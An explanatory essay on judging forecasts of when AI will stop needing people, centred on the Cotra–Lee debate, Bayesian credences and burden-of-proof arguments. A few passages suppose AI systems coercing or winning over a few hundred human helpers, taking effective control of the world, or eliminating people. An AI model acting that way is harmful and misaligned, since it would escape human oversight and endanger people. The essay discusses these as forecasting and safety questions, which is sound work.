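# How to judge confident claims about whether AI will keep needing people

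## What is claimed when someone says AI will, or will not, always need people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) currently depends on a great deal of human work. People write the text that models learn from, design the training methods, mine the ores, build the chips and power stations, check the answers and pay the bills. Some forecasters expect AI to take over all of this work within about a decade, while others expect it to need people for much longer, perhaps permanently. Nobody has yet built an AI that doesn't need people, so both sides rely on indirect evidence, and how well that evidence supports either side depends on exactly what that side claims.

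In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when to expect "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI that could sustain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. He thinks it is as likely as not within 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. His doubts come largely from reporting on delivery robots and driverless cars.

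Lee's figures imply an 80 to 90% chance that self-sufficient AI will eventually arrive, and he told Cotra that he did not want to defend a strong claim of "never". So neither of them believes that AI will always need people, and anyone who cites Lee in support of that claim is relying on someone who thinks it improbable. They disagree by at least forty years about when self-sufficient AI will arrive.

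### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Cotra (2026) proposed the milestone in a January essay, *Self-sufficient AI*, because the usual target, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work), had become too vague to argue about. Her replacement is a thought experiment in which every human suddenly dies. The AI systems count as self-sufficient if they, together with the chips, factories, robots and power plants behind them, could go on copying themselves indefinitely.

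To avoid powering down, the AIs would first have to operate robots that maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house the chips, since all of these wear out. The definition also requires growth. Cotra suggests the AIs could multiply for a while by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that they would need more hardware, which means mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, making the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns using light), and building data centres and new sources of power. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to take scientific knowledge well beyond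 what people have now.

Globaia, which publishes an online atlas of AI's physical supply chain, counts 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk conversation, pressed Cotra on the obscure stages far upstream, where nobody has much incentive to automate. Cotra pointed to general-purpose robotics. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from the same very broad training, and she expects physical work to follow a similar pattern.

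Cotra's definition also depends on what people have actually installed. Suppose an AI could run every power plant on Earth through robots, but human crews still did the work. If everyone died, the grid might fail before the AI could build the robots, so it would not be self-sufficient. Cotra regards this as an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate themselves as soon as AI can do the job, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes nearly the opposite view of technology in general. In his experience, making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and people wrongly assume that supply chains and customer support will just happen. A reader who agrees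 with Brooks can accept everything Cotra expects about AI's abilities and still reject her date.

Cotra chose the milestone because of its link to human extinction. AIs that killed everyone before they could look after themselves would die out too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) derives much the same result from a formal model in which shocks disable AI systems, which must then be restored. If only people can restore them, an AI population that eliminates people does not survive the next shock. This result holds only under that condition, and it gives no reason to expect the condition to end in 2036 or at any other time.

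Cotra acknowledges that complete self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and she suggests weaker ones based on how many people AI still requires, such as a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. In one version, a thousand people without special training do the remaining physical jobs, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can direct them. Lee agrees that such an arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people entirely, but he thinks a thousand people would be too few. If a robot at a mine in Chile does 99% of a job, somebody still has to be in Chile for the other 1%, and the same is true of work in crawl spaces and on telephone poles all over the world. His own figure was tens of millions, though he then said he did not know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra's guess for today's AI systems is also tens of millions, and she would like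 somebody to do a proper count. The number matters for safety long before it reaches zero, because AIs that need only a few hundred helpers could get by on people they had coerced or won over.

### Five kinds of dependence

In Cotra's thought experiment, everything people supply disappears at once. In practice, AI depends on people for several things, and there is no reason why those things should all stop mattering in the same year.

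One is human data. Mercor, a company that finds experts for AI laboratories, has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists in its network and pays out over $4 million a day, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS. The experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer.

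AI also depends on people for research into how to build better models. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagined barring every human from AI research and handing the work to giant teams of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). She thought the agents would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but said she would not be shocked to learn that they could already keep making some progress, with difficulty.

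Lee and Cotra argue most about AI's dependence on people for physical work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds in *How fast could robot production scale up* that most humanoid robots now on sale cannot do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing.

Somebody also has to check the results. The contractors in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* judge models' reasoning and grade their output for accuracy. The figure in the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) is the top advertised rate for attorneys. The need for checking overlaps with the need for data, since the grades go back into training, but it is separate. Even if a model had been trained on every legal text, its developer might still need a lawyer to tell a sound brief from one that only seems sound.

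The last thing AI might need from people is permission and money. Fortune (2025) reported Bill Gates's prediction that within ten years the world would not need humans "for most things". Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"* records that when he was asked about it on television, he began his answer with "Well, we'll decide". People own the companies, write the laws and buy the products, and they can keep an activity for themselves if they want to.

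"AI will always need us" can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. Suppose that in 2045 machines mine, make chips, do research and check their own results without human help, but the law requires a human signature for every new data centre. AI then needs people only for permission. If everyone died, the rule would no longer apply, and the AIs would pass Cotra's test. AI could also need people for physical work but not for permission. Cotra thinks that AI systems might take effective control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

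Even forecasters who expect AI to take over human work soon expect it to happen in stages. Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, report Cotra's view that AI will outdo the best human experts at any remote computer work by the early 2030s, and that physical automation may follow a year or two later. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers a machine-run industry in space and concludes that dependence on resources under human control is "neither binary nor permanent" and could shrink gradually over several decades to a century.

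Some writers argue that AI will always need people for their tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people have but cannot put into words or symbols. The computer scientist Peter Denning argues that machine learning cannot acquire it, in a new book summarised by InternetUA's *ШІ ніколи не стане людиною* (2026). Lee appeals to tacit knowledge more cautiously. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that very work because it is profitable, or else AIs will become good enough at learning to read the textbook, do the job badly and improve by trial and error. Lee's argument supports a delay. Denning's would support "always", except that on the same account he thinks networks of AI agents are beginning to form tacit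 knowledge of their own. If machines can acquire such knowledge, a chip factory need not get it from people.

### Four details that change the claim

Saying that AI will not need people is different from saying that it can do without them. The second claim is about ability, and it would be true even if the ability were never used. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that some jobs will stay with people even after transformative AI (TAI) outperforms them at all cognitive and physical labour. If that is right, a world full of employed people would not show that AI needed them. Claims about the future also often include "must". Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) observes that technology leaders reassure the public that there "will — and must — always be" humans in the loop. "Must" expresses a rule that someone wants kept, and good reasons for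 the rule are not evidence that everyone will keep it.

The period a claim covers matters just as much. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says people still have an edge in top-level creativity, manual dexterity and empathy, and NDTV's *Three Most AI Resilient Skills, According To Godfather Of AI* notes that this describes only the present. Leaving out that qualification turns "not yet" into "never". Undated claims also can't be settled, because there is always another day on which "AI will one day manage without us" could come true or "AI will always need us" could prove false. Even the form of the question affects the answer. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which answers differed hugely depending on whether the question gave a year and asked for a probability, or asked for a year instead.

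Gates's phrase "most things" doesn't specify how many people would still be needed. If AI did 99% of every job but could not continue unless people did the remaining 1%, people would be unnecessary for most things, yet AI would depend on them completely.

The last detail is the difference between "needs" and "works better with", which Planned Obsolescence defines precisely. Let Q be a sector's output with people and AI working together, A its output if all the people left, and H its output if all the AIs left.

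| Milestone | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | A is above zero | AI gets something done alone, however badly |
| Parity | A is greater than H | Losing the AIs would cost more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | A is greater than Q | Output rises when the people leave |

Farming has not reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters multiply a farmer's output many times, but if every farm worker stopped, there would be no harvest. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner no longer improves a computer's play. "AI needs people" stops being true of a sector at adequacy, while "AI works better with people" can stay true until supremacy. People who disagree about whether AI needs us are often defending different claims, and both can be right. Cotra thought AI research was very near adequacy and expected parity a couple of years after that. She expected every stage to come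 later for AI production, meaning the whole stack of chips, factories and power plants. She adds that among people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

### Making a vague claim risky

Martin A. Mills, an anthropologist at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *Replaced by bots?* (2025) that AI will keep depending on people for data. He writes that AI "cannot replace us because it depends so deeply" on human words and deeds. Models need a constant supply of fresh human material, he says, because when they train on their own output instead, small errors compound until quality collapses. As AI text spreads, clean human text becomes harder to find.

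Still, it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. "Depends" might refer to the books and articles that people have already written, or to what they will write next year. The difference is large, because existing libraries would survive the death of every author, and an AI that needed only the libraries could pass Cotra's test. "Us" might mean academics or everybody. There is no date. A version that could turn out false would go something like this:

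> Before the end of 2035, no developer will produce an AI model that matches the best model of the day on an agreed set of reasoning and practical tests without using text, recordings or grading that people produced after 2026.

One counterexample would disprove the rewritten claim. Mills might object that the tests leave out knowledge of current events, which he thinks requires fresh human material, and he could propose other tests. It would be useful to have that argument in advance. The claim might also survive to 2035 only because developers found human data cheap and helpful and never seriously tried to do without it, so we would learn less from its survival than from its failure.

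Other claims are hard to treat this way. Entrepreneur's *The 1 Skill AI Will Never Master* holds that persuasion, "understood properly as 'shared action'", "will always require a uniquely human touch". If a chatbot talked a thousand people into changing their minds, a defender could reply that this was not persuasion properly understood. Gates's opposite forecast also needs its terms defined, starting with a list of the things and a figure for "most".

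### Credence and evidence

Once a claim is specific enough to turn out false, a person can assign it a probability, called a credence. Lee's "less than 10%" and Cotra's "more likely than not" are both credences. The credence someone holds before considering a particular piece of evidence is the prior. How much the evidence should change it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the claim.

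The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A credence of 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 3 to 2. Bayes' rule then says:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A reader might give the rewritten version of Mills's claim a 60% probability, then learn that Mercor pays experts over $4 million a day. If developers will still need fresh human data in 2035, heavy spending on it in 2026 is very likely, perhaps 90%. If they won't, the spending is still fairly likely, perhaps 75%, because a laboratory that plans to do without experts has to learn from them first. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.8 and the probability from 60% to about 64%. These inputs are invented for the example, and a reader may prefer others, but only strange ones would make the spending strong evidence for the claim.

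People in the trade draw much bolder conclusions from it, in both directions. When Mercor, which sells human expertise, reached a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, wrote that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it" and that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Dagens PS writes of the same business that each error an expert finds makes the model slightly better at managing without the expert. We would expect the payments if either account were true, so they are little help in deciding between them.

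The same rule shows how far apart Lee and Cotra are. Lee's credence that self-sufficient AI will arrive in the next 20 years is under 10%, so his credence for the next 10 must be under 10% too, which is odds of less than 1 to 9. To move to even odds, he would need evidence more than nine times as probable if self-sufficient AI arrives within the decade as if it doesn't.

How far to trust a person's credences depends on their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models, gets painful but useful feedback quickly. Dagens PS reports that he constructs problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, types them into the latest ChatGPT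 and gets the answer in half an hour.

### Why the evidence is thin

We can't learn about self-sufficient AI in the same way, because there are no earlier cases to show how often such things happen. It is also far enough off that most of what we can observe now fits an early arrival and a late one about equally well. For instance, production of humanoid robots is growing fast, but Epoch AI warns that doubling is easy when starting from a few hundred machines, and most current demand has little to do with useful work. Epoch calls the trend "not zero evidence", and much of the other evidence in this debate is about as weak.

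These claims will take years to test, and the results may never be clear. Cotra's ten years end in early 2036, and Lee's twenty about a decade later. Even then, nobody will remove all the people to see whether the machines can keep running without them. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, people do occasional tasks, and it is unclear how replaceable those people are. She sees the same difficulty in AI research, because no company would hand its research over to AIs when they were only just able to do it.

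When there is so little to constrain a forecast, a change in the forecaster's method can shift it more than events do. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress, revised its model, and its median date for the full automation of coding shifted by roughly three to five years from its April forecast. Most of the shift came from changes in how the group modelled the automation of AI research, and less came from evidence that had appeared since April. Forecasters of coding at least get new results every week, which they don't have for a question such as whether AI could mine quartz in a world without people.

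## Who has to prove what?

When people can't settle a question with evidence, they often argue about who has to prove what. For example, nobody has shown whether AI will ever run its own mines and chip factories, but people who doubt it and people who expect it each treat the other side's lack of proof as support for their own view.

The phrase "burden of proof" is used for three different things. In a debate, it means the duty to argue for what you assert. For someone weighing evidence, it means how strong the evidence must be to raise a credence from its starting point to some higher figure. For someone deciding what to do, it means how probable a harm must be to justify preventing it. A homeowner can have good enough reason to buy fire insurance even though she would lose a debate in which she had to show that her house will burn down.

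### The duty to argue

In *Burden of Proof* (1988), the philosopher Douglas Walton defines the debater's burden as the strength of argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. That strength depends on what everyone already accepts. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* gives the example of dinosaurs. Someone who says they are extinct doesn't normally have to produce evidence, while someone who denies it does. The paper distinguishes having evidence from providing it. Everyone needs adequate grounds for their beliefs. The duty to state those grounds can fall on one person at a time, and it passes to the other once they have stated them, because conversations would otherwise make no progress.

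Saying "the burden is on you" settles whose turn it is to argue, but it doesn't change how probable either view is. Walton describes a customer who had lost her receipt and claimed compensation from a dry cleaner for a missing dress. The cleaner's books had no record of the dress, and the judge ruled for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she had handed it over. The ruling was reasonable, but she may still have been telling the truth.

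Courts need rules about the burden of proof because they have to reach a verdict. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that people in a critical discussion often want only to raise or lower their degree of belief, and whether it passes a particular threshold may not matter. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends the comparison with law and argues that everyday burdens have a similar structure in some important respects. But Hahn and Oaksford's point seems more useful for a question that will stay open until at least 2036, because no verdict is due and neither side has to win by default.

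Failing to find proof of a claim can be evidence against it. In another of Walton's examples, a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy, and the investigators reasonably conclude that he probably isn't. Suppose such an investigation would miss a real spy 10% of the time and would find nothing on an innocent man 95% of the time. Finding nothing is then 9.5 times as likely if Bob is innocent as if he is a spy, which is a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favour of innocence. The absence of a self-sufficient AI so far is much weaker evidence that there will never be one. We would expect to see none in 2026 whether the first one arrives in 2045 or never, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

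### How much evidence a wild claim needs

People often respond to forecasts that AI will transform the world this century by saying that such a wild claim needs very good arguments. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had this reaction himself and examined it in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He thinks it usually comes from a low prior, meaning that some simple way of looking at the claim makes it very unlikely before we consider the arguments for it. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, for example, the small share of startups that end up like Google gives us a starting probability, and we can then ask what makes hers different.

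Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" mainly to mean AI that can automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. Such AI might still depend on human miners and electricians, so his forecasts of when it will arrive are not forecasts of when AI will be self-sufficient. But his approach to the burden of proof works for both.

How much evidence a reader needs depends heavily on the prior. A reader who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%. A reader who starts at 8%, or odds of 1 to 11.5, needs a ratio of only 11.5, and one who starts at 18% needs about 4.6. These three priors match the estimates in a report that Karnofsky relies on, which uses little except how long and how hard people have tried to build AI. It puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1% and 18%, with a best guess of 8%. The spending on human experts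 at Mercor had an illustrative ratio of 1.2. The reader at 8% would need 14 independent pieces of evidence that weak to reach 50%, and the reader at 1% would need 26.

Karnofsky's own forecasts were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also made a much broader claim, giving a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. The ratios below follow from his figures.

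| Way of setting the prior | Prior | Karnofsky's figure | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past effort to build AI, arrival by 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Past effort to build AI, arrival by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Past effort to build AI, arrival by 2100 | 20% | Two-thirds | 8 |
| This is the most important of 100,000 centuries | 0.001% | 15% | About 17,600 |
| The same, allowing for how early in history we live | 0.1% | 15% | About 176 |

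The figure of 100,000 centuries assumes that people have existed for up to five million years and will last about as long again. Karnofsky objects that a species with billions of years ahead of it is still at its beginning, when important events are more likely. He reaches a prior of about 1 in 1,000 and acknowledges that this still leaves a considerable burden of proof. A sceptic might find AI by 2060 and the most important century equally wild, but the first claim needs a ratio of 6.7 and the second needs one in the hundreds or thousands. It therefore helps to say which claim seems wild, and compared with what.

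Another reason for doubt is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and the kind of AI Karnofsky describes might make it grow by 100% a year or more. He finds this objection reasonable, and it makes him especially sceptical that such AI will arrive by 2036. He answers that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of history, and that one projection of the long trend gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He is less persuaded by the complaint that people have always said AI would arrive soon. By his reading of the history, expectations of human-level AI were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but there was no long series of such periods.

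He also dislikes general rules such as "don't believe anything that sounds wild", because some people presumably will live in the most important century and the rule would reliably mislead them. This is a fair objection to refusing to consider evidence, but a weaker one to starting with a low prior, which evidence can overcome. Any sensible rule will also mislead a few people in very unusual circumstances.

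Karnofsky sometimes relies on the other side's lack of arguments too. In *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, a later post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that specific arguments for a date after 2100 are close to nonexistent, and that he doesn't see how anyone gets below about a one-third chance of transformative AI this century. But his own table of priors allows a lower figure. Someone who starts from 20% by 2100 and finds the details of AI progress uninformative will stay at 20%, without needing a specific argument for a late date. Moving from 20% to one-third still requires evidence, though a likelihood ratio of 2 is enough.

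People often compress all this into the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. If "extraordinary claim" means a low prior and "extraordinary evidence" means a high likelihood ratio, the saying follows from Bayes' rule. But evidence with a high likelihood ratio can look ordinary. Before a lottery draw, a given number might have a one in ten million chance of winning. If a newspaper then reports that number as the winner, we believe it, even if the newspaper gets one result in a thousand wrong. A misprint would hardly ever produce that exact number, so the likelihood ratio is about ten billion.

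The saying is misleading when people take "extraordinary" to mean important or strange instead of improbable. Machines that run their own supply chains would matter enormously, but that alone doesn't make them unlikely. Karnofsky notes that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. Someone in 1700 would have found a forecast of that growth very strange.

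### Whether one side carries more of the load

One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. This is a standard example in the philosophy of science, associated with Karl Popper. "AI will always need people" has the same form, and its defenders might conclude that we should accept it until somebody builds an AI that doesn't need people. Their opponents can argue in reverse that if AI could never manage without people, there would be some provable obstacle, and that until somebody identifies it, we should assume AI will eventually manage without them.

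Neither move works. The swan example shows how people could settle a claim, not how probable the claim is today. Europeans who had seen thousands of white swans had no proof that Australia lacked black ones, and anyone who disagreed would have had no proof that it had any. So both sides of the AI question should give reasons for the probability they assign.

Giving both sides the same burden of proof doesn't mean giving each a 50% probability. If the options are that AI stops needing people "by 2100" or "not by 2100", equal probabilities give this century a half. If the options are "this century", "next century" and "later or never", they give it a third. Only the list of options has changed, so anyone who starts from equal probabilities has to defend their list.

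Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think the burden of proof is uneven. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. They say anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon has to argue that non-biological intelligence is feasible and that we could identify it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. People who call the transformation inevitable have to be certain of all this. Fisher and Severini don't think such arguments are impossible, particularly for those who claim only that transformation is likely.

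A list of requirements matters because their probabilities multiply. If a forecast depends on three independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. To be 95% sure of all three, a forecaster needs to be more than 98% sure of each one.

Still, the list seems too long. Steady, non-exponential progress could also produce AGI, only later. And a machine could keep a power station running, which is what matters for self-sufficiency, even if people didn't recognise its intelligence. Fisher and Severini also show that sceptics make large assumptions too. Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of exponential forecasts, expects growth to follow S-shaped curves that level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and got a ceiling of about 72%, though he offered it as a rough illustration. Use in the United States has since reached about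 92% and is still rising.

Other sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make meaningful predictions about technology over such long periods. That is a reason to give no probability at all, so a person who takes this view can't consistently say that self-sufficient AI is very unlikely, since that is also a long-range prediction.

How much someone has to prove depends more on what they claim than on which side they are on. The claim that AI won't stop needing people by 2036 is true if even one necessary step takes too long. The claim that AI will never stop needing people is true only if every possible route fails for as long as anyone could try, so it can't be more probable than the 2036 claim and is almost certainly less probable. Likewise, claiming that AI will inevitably stop needing people by 2045 requires much more proof than claiming that it possibly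 will.

Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of "never" at 10 to 20%. A reader who started at 20% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 76 to become 95% sure of "never", and a reader who started at 10% would need a ratio of 171. Going from an 80% to a 99% chance of eventual arrival takes a ratio of about 25. No finite likelihood ratio can raise a probability below 100% to 100%, so people who literally mean "never" or "inevitably" need something closer to a proof.

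### An attempt to prove "never"

One attempt is the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, in which Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. The computer scientist William J. Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, sets out their reasoning and replies to it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). Slightly condensed, the premises are:

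1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the brain.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.

If all of these are true, nobody can engineer human-level intelligence, let alone anything beyond it.

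Rapaport thinks the opening premise misdescribes the aim of AI. Researchers want to find out how much of thinking a computer can do, which doesn't require copying a brain. He also notes that the premise mentions the brain's functions, which leaves open whether something other than a brain could perform them.

He grants that the brain is a complex system, but he worries that Landgrebe and Smith define complex systems almost as systems that nobody can model predictively, so that much of their conclusion is already in the definition. The textbook on complex systems that they cite contradicts them and describes such systems as algorithmic.

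The claim that engineers must emulate the brain is weaker. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the inner workings of a process in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers but can fly. Human abilities also vary from person to person, so a machine would only have to fall somewhere within that range.

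Most of the argument rests on the claim of mathematical impossibility. Rapaport points out that "cannot" might mean that mathematicians know of no method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but much of their support is for the first, with phrases such as "any existing form of mathematics". They compare their claim to the theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but their claim has no proof. They support the claim that no revolution in mathematics will help by appealing to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

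Rapaport also asks why the model has to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers don't have it. A car that had fewer serious accidents than a person would be good enough for most purposes. People manage with a very incomplete understanding of the world. He suggests that an incomplete model might even be necessary, since a mind that tried to take in everything could never act.

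These objections are convincing against the claim that AGI is impossible. They don't show that AGI is near, or even that anybody will build it, because a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it is bad. Landgrebe and Smith might be right that modelling complex systems is extremely hard, which would be a reason to expect AGI later.

Even if Landgrebe and Smith's argument were sound, it would not show that AI will always need people. It concerns a single machine with general human-level intelligence, and they accept that narrower systems work. A large collection of narrow systems might pass Ajeya Cotra's test. To rule that out, someone would have to show that at least one essential job in the supply chain requires human-like general intelligence.

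### Getting a prediction out of a philosophical argument

An argument that something is impossible can be useful even if it fails as a proof, provided it leads to a prediction somebody can check. To get such a prediction, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, propose looking for the most reasonable version of the argument that observations could show to be false, and then for hidden assumptions that connect it to its conclusion. The original author may not accept the result. Because the aim is to learn something, Armstrong and his colleagues warn against weakening an argument one dislikes or overstating one's own.

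One example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem that AI is impossible. Any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic has a sentence G that amounts to "there is no proof of G in this system". If the system could prove G, it would prove something false, so a consistent system can't prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas held that a machine is a formal system and so can't see that G is true, while people can see it from outside the system.

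The conclusion is hard to test as it stands because it sets no limit on what a machine could do. An AI might run every factory on Earth and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the intuition behind the argument as the idea that such sentences will cause real trouble for people building AI. From this they derive a prediction that developers can check: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". The hidden assumption is that a real program on a real computer behaves like an idealised reasoner that instantly knows everything its logic implies. People manage despite being inconsistent and missing most of the consequences of their beliefs, and a program might too.

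The new prediction is much weaker than "AI is impossible" and more likely to be true. Armstrong and colleagues found that this happens often. They discuss a mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. A program could still outperform every human in every situation that a human will ever meet.

The same method works on Landgrebe and Smith's claim that it is impossible even to begin collecting the enormous amount of data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. That is a prediction about machines, and by 2023 Rapaport could reply that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, though he doubts that it understands anything. A similar prediction about dependence on people could be that any chip factory left to machines for a year will stop because of a fault that only a human can repair. A factory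 that ran for the whole year would be strong evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's view, while one that stopped would give it some support, though engineers might fix the problem in the next version.

### An attempt to prove "inevitably"

The opposite claim also has a history, which Fisher and Severini trace. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that a technological "singularity", a point at which progress outruns human understanding, was bound to come. He thought we could be more certain that it would happen than how. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he named three causes: technological progress keeps accelerating, intelligent machines will eventually design better ones, and the rewards are so large that competitors will stop at nothing to get there first.

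The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to turn the acceleration into a law. He accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but he argues that because each one builds on the last, the succession of S-shaped curves adds up to endless exponential growth. He traces this growth from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life and brains, to the merging of human and machine intelligence, which he expects in the mid-2040s and has called our destiny.

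Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who takes the prospect seriously, named two conditions that nobody can guarantee: present trends have to continue, and superintelligence has to be technically feasible. He thinks both are likely, but that isn't enough to call the outcome inevitable.

There is also some evidence against perpetual acceleration. Fisher and Severini cite economists who estimate that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, so that each new advance takes more effort than the last. More researchers, or AI doing the research, might make up for this, but nothing in the past curve ensures that they will.

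Armstrong and colleagues test Kurzweil's law by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. A meteor impact could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have begun a small industrial revolution, or a second and worse Black Death might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. If any of these was possible, the dates on Kurzweil's curve depended on luck, and a law that fixed them would contradict much of what biologists and historians believe. Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, does much better on this test. It's hard to think of a small change to the last fifty years that would have kept modern civilisation going but stopped computers from improving exponentially. This supports a forecast of more computing power, but it is little evidence of whether robots will learn to repair power lines. Volunteers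 judged 42% of Kurzweil's dated predictions true or weakly true, but that record doesn't answer the objection that the dates on his curve depended on luck.

Vinge's point about competition is stronger, because we can watch companies and governments compete. But it shows only that people will try very hard, not that they will succeed. Competing is also a human choice. Fisher and Severini suggest that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Governments and companies that didn't believe it might act differently, and AI would still need their permission and money.

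### Deciding before anyone has proved anything

People must make many decisions before either side has proved its case. Walton imagines a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. It makes sense for him to handle it as if it were, even with no evidence that it is, because being careful takes almost no effort and a mistake could kill someone. His caution isn't evidence that the gun is loaded.

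If a precaution would prevent a loss completely, it is worth taking when

probability of the harm × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

or, equivalently, when the probability is greater than the cost divided by the loss. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, only half the loss counts. Jurors face a similar calculation. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) describes a juror who convicts once the probability of guilt reaches a threshold, and relates that threshold to W, the social cost of a wrongful conviction, and R, the benefit of a correct one. Convicting is worthwhile when the probability is above W / (W + R). If a wrongful conviction does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 90%. The threshold varies with the crime, since W and R do.

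Suppose Cotra gives self-sufficient AI a 55% chance of arriving within ten years and Lee gives it 3%. Both figures fit what they have said, though neither has stated those exact numbers. The costs and losses below are invented for illustration.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented if self-sufficient AI arrives | Threshold | Lee, at 3% | Cotra, at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the people AI still needs, every year | $5 million | $1 billion | 0.5% | Act | Act |
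| Keep human crews trained to run the power grid without AI | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% | Don't act | Act |
| Ban further automation of chip factories for ten years | $800 billion | $1 trillion | 80% | Don't act | Don't act |

Lee's and Cotra's probabilities differ by a factor of eighteen, but they disagree about only one of the three precautions. Lee could support the yearly count without changing his mind. Two people who agree on the costs and losses will make the same decision unless the threshold falls between their probabilities. Estimating a precaution's cost can therefore be more useful than continuing to argue about the date.

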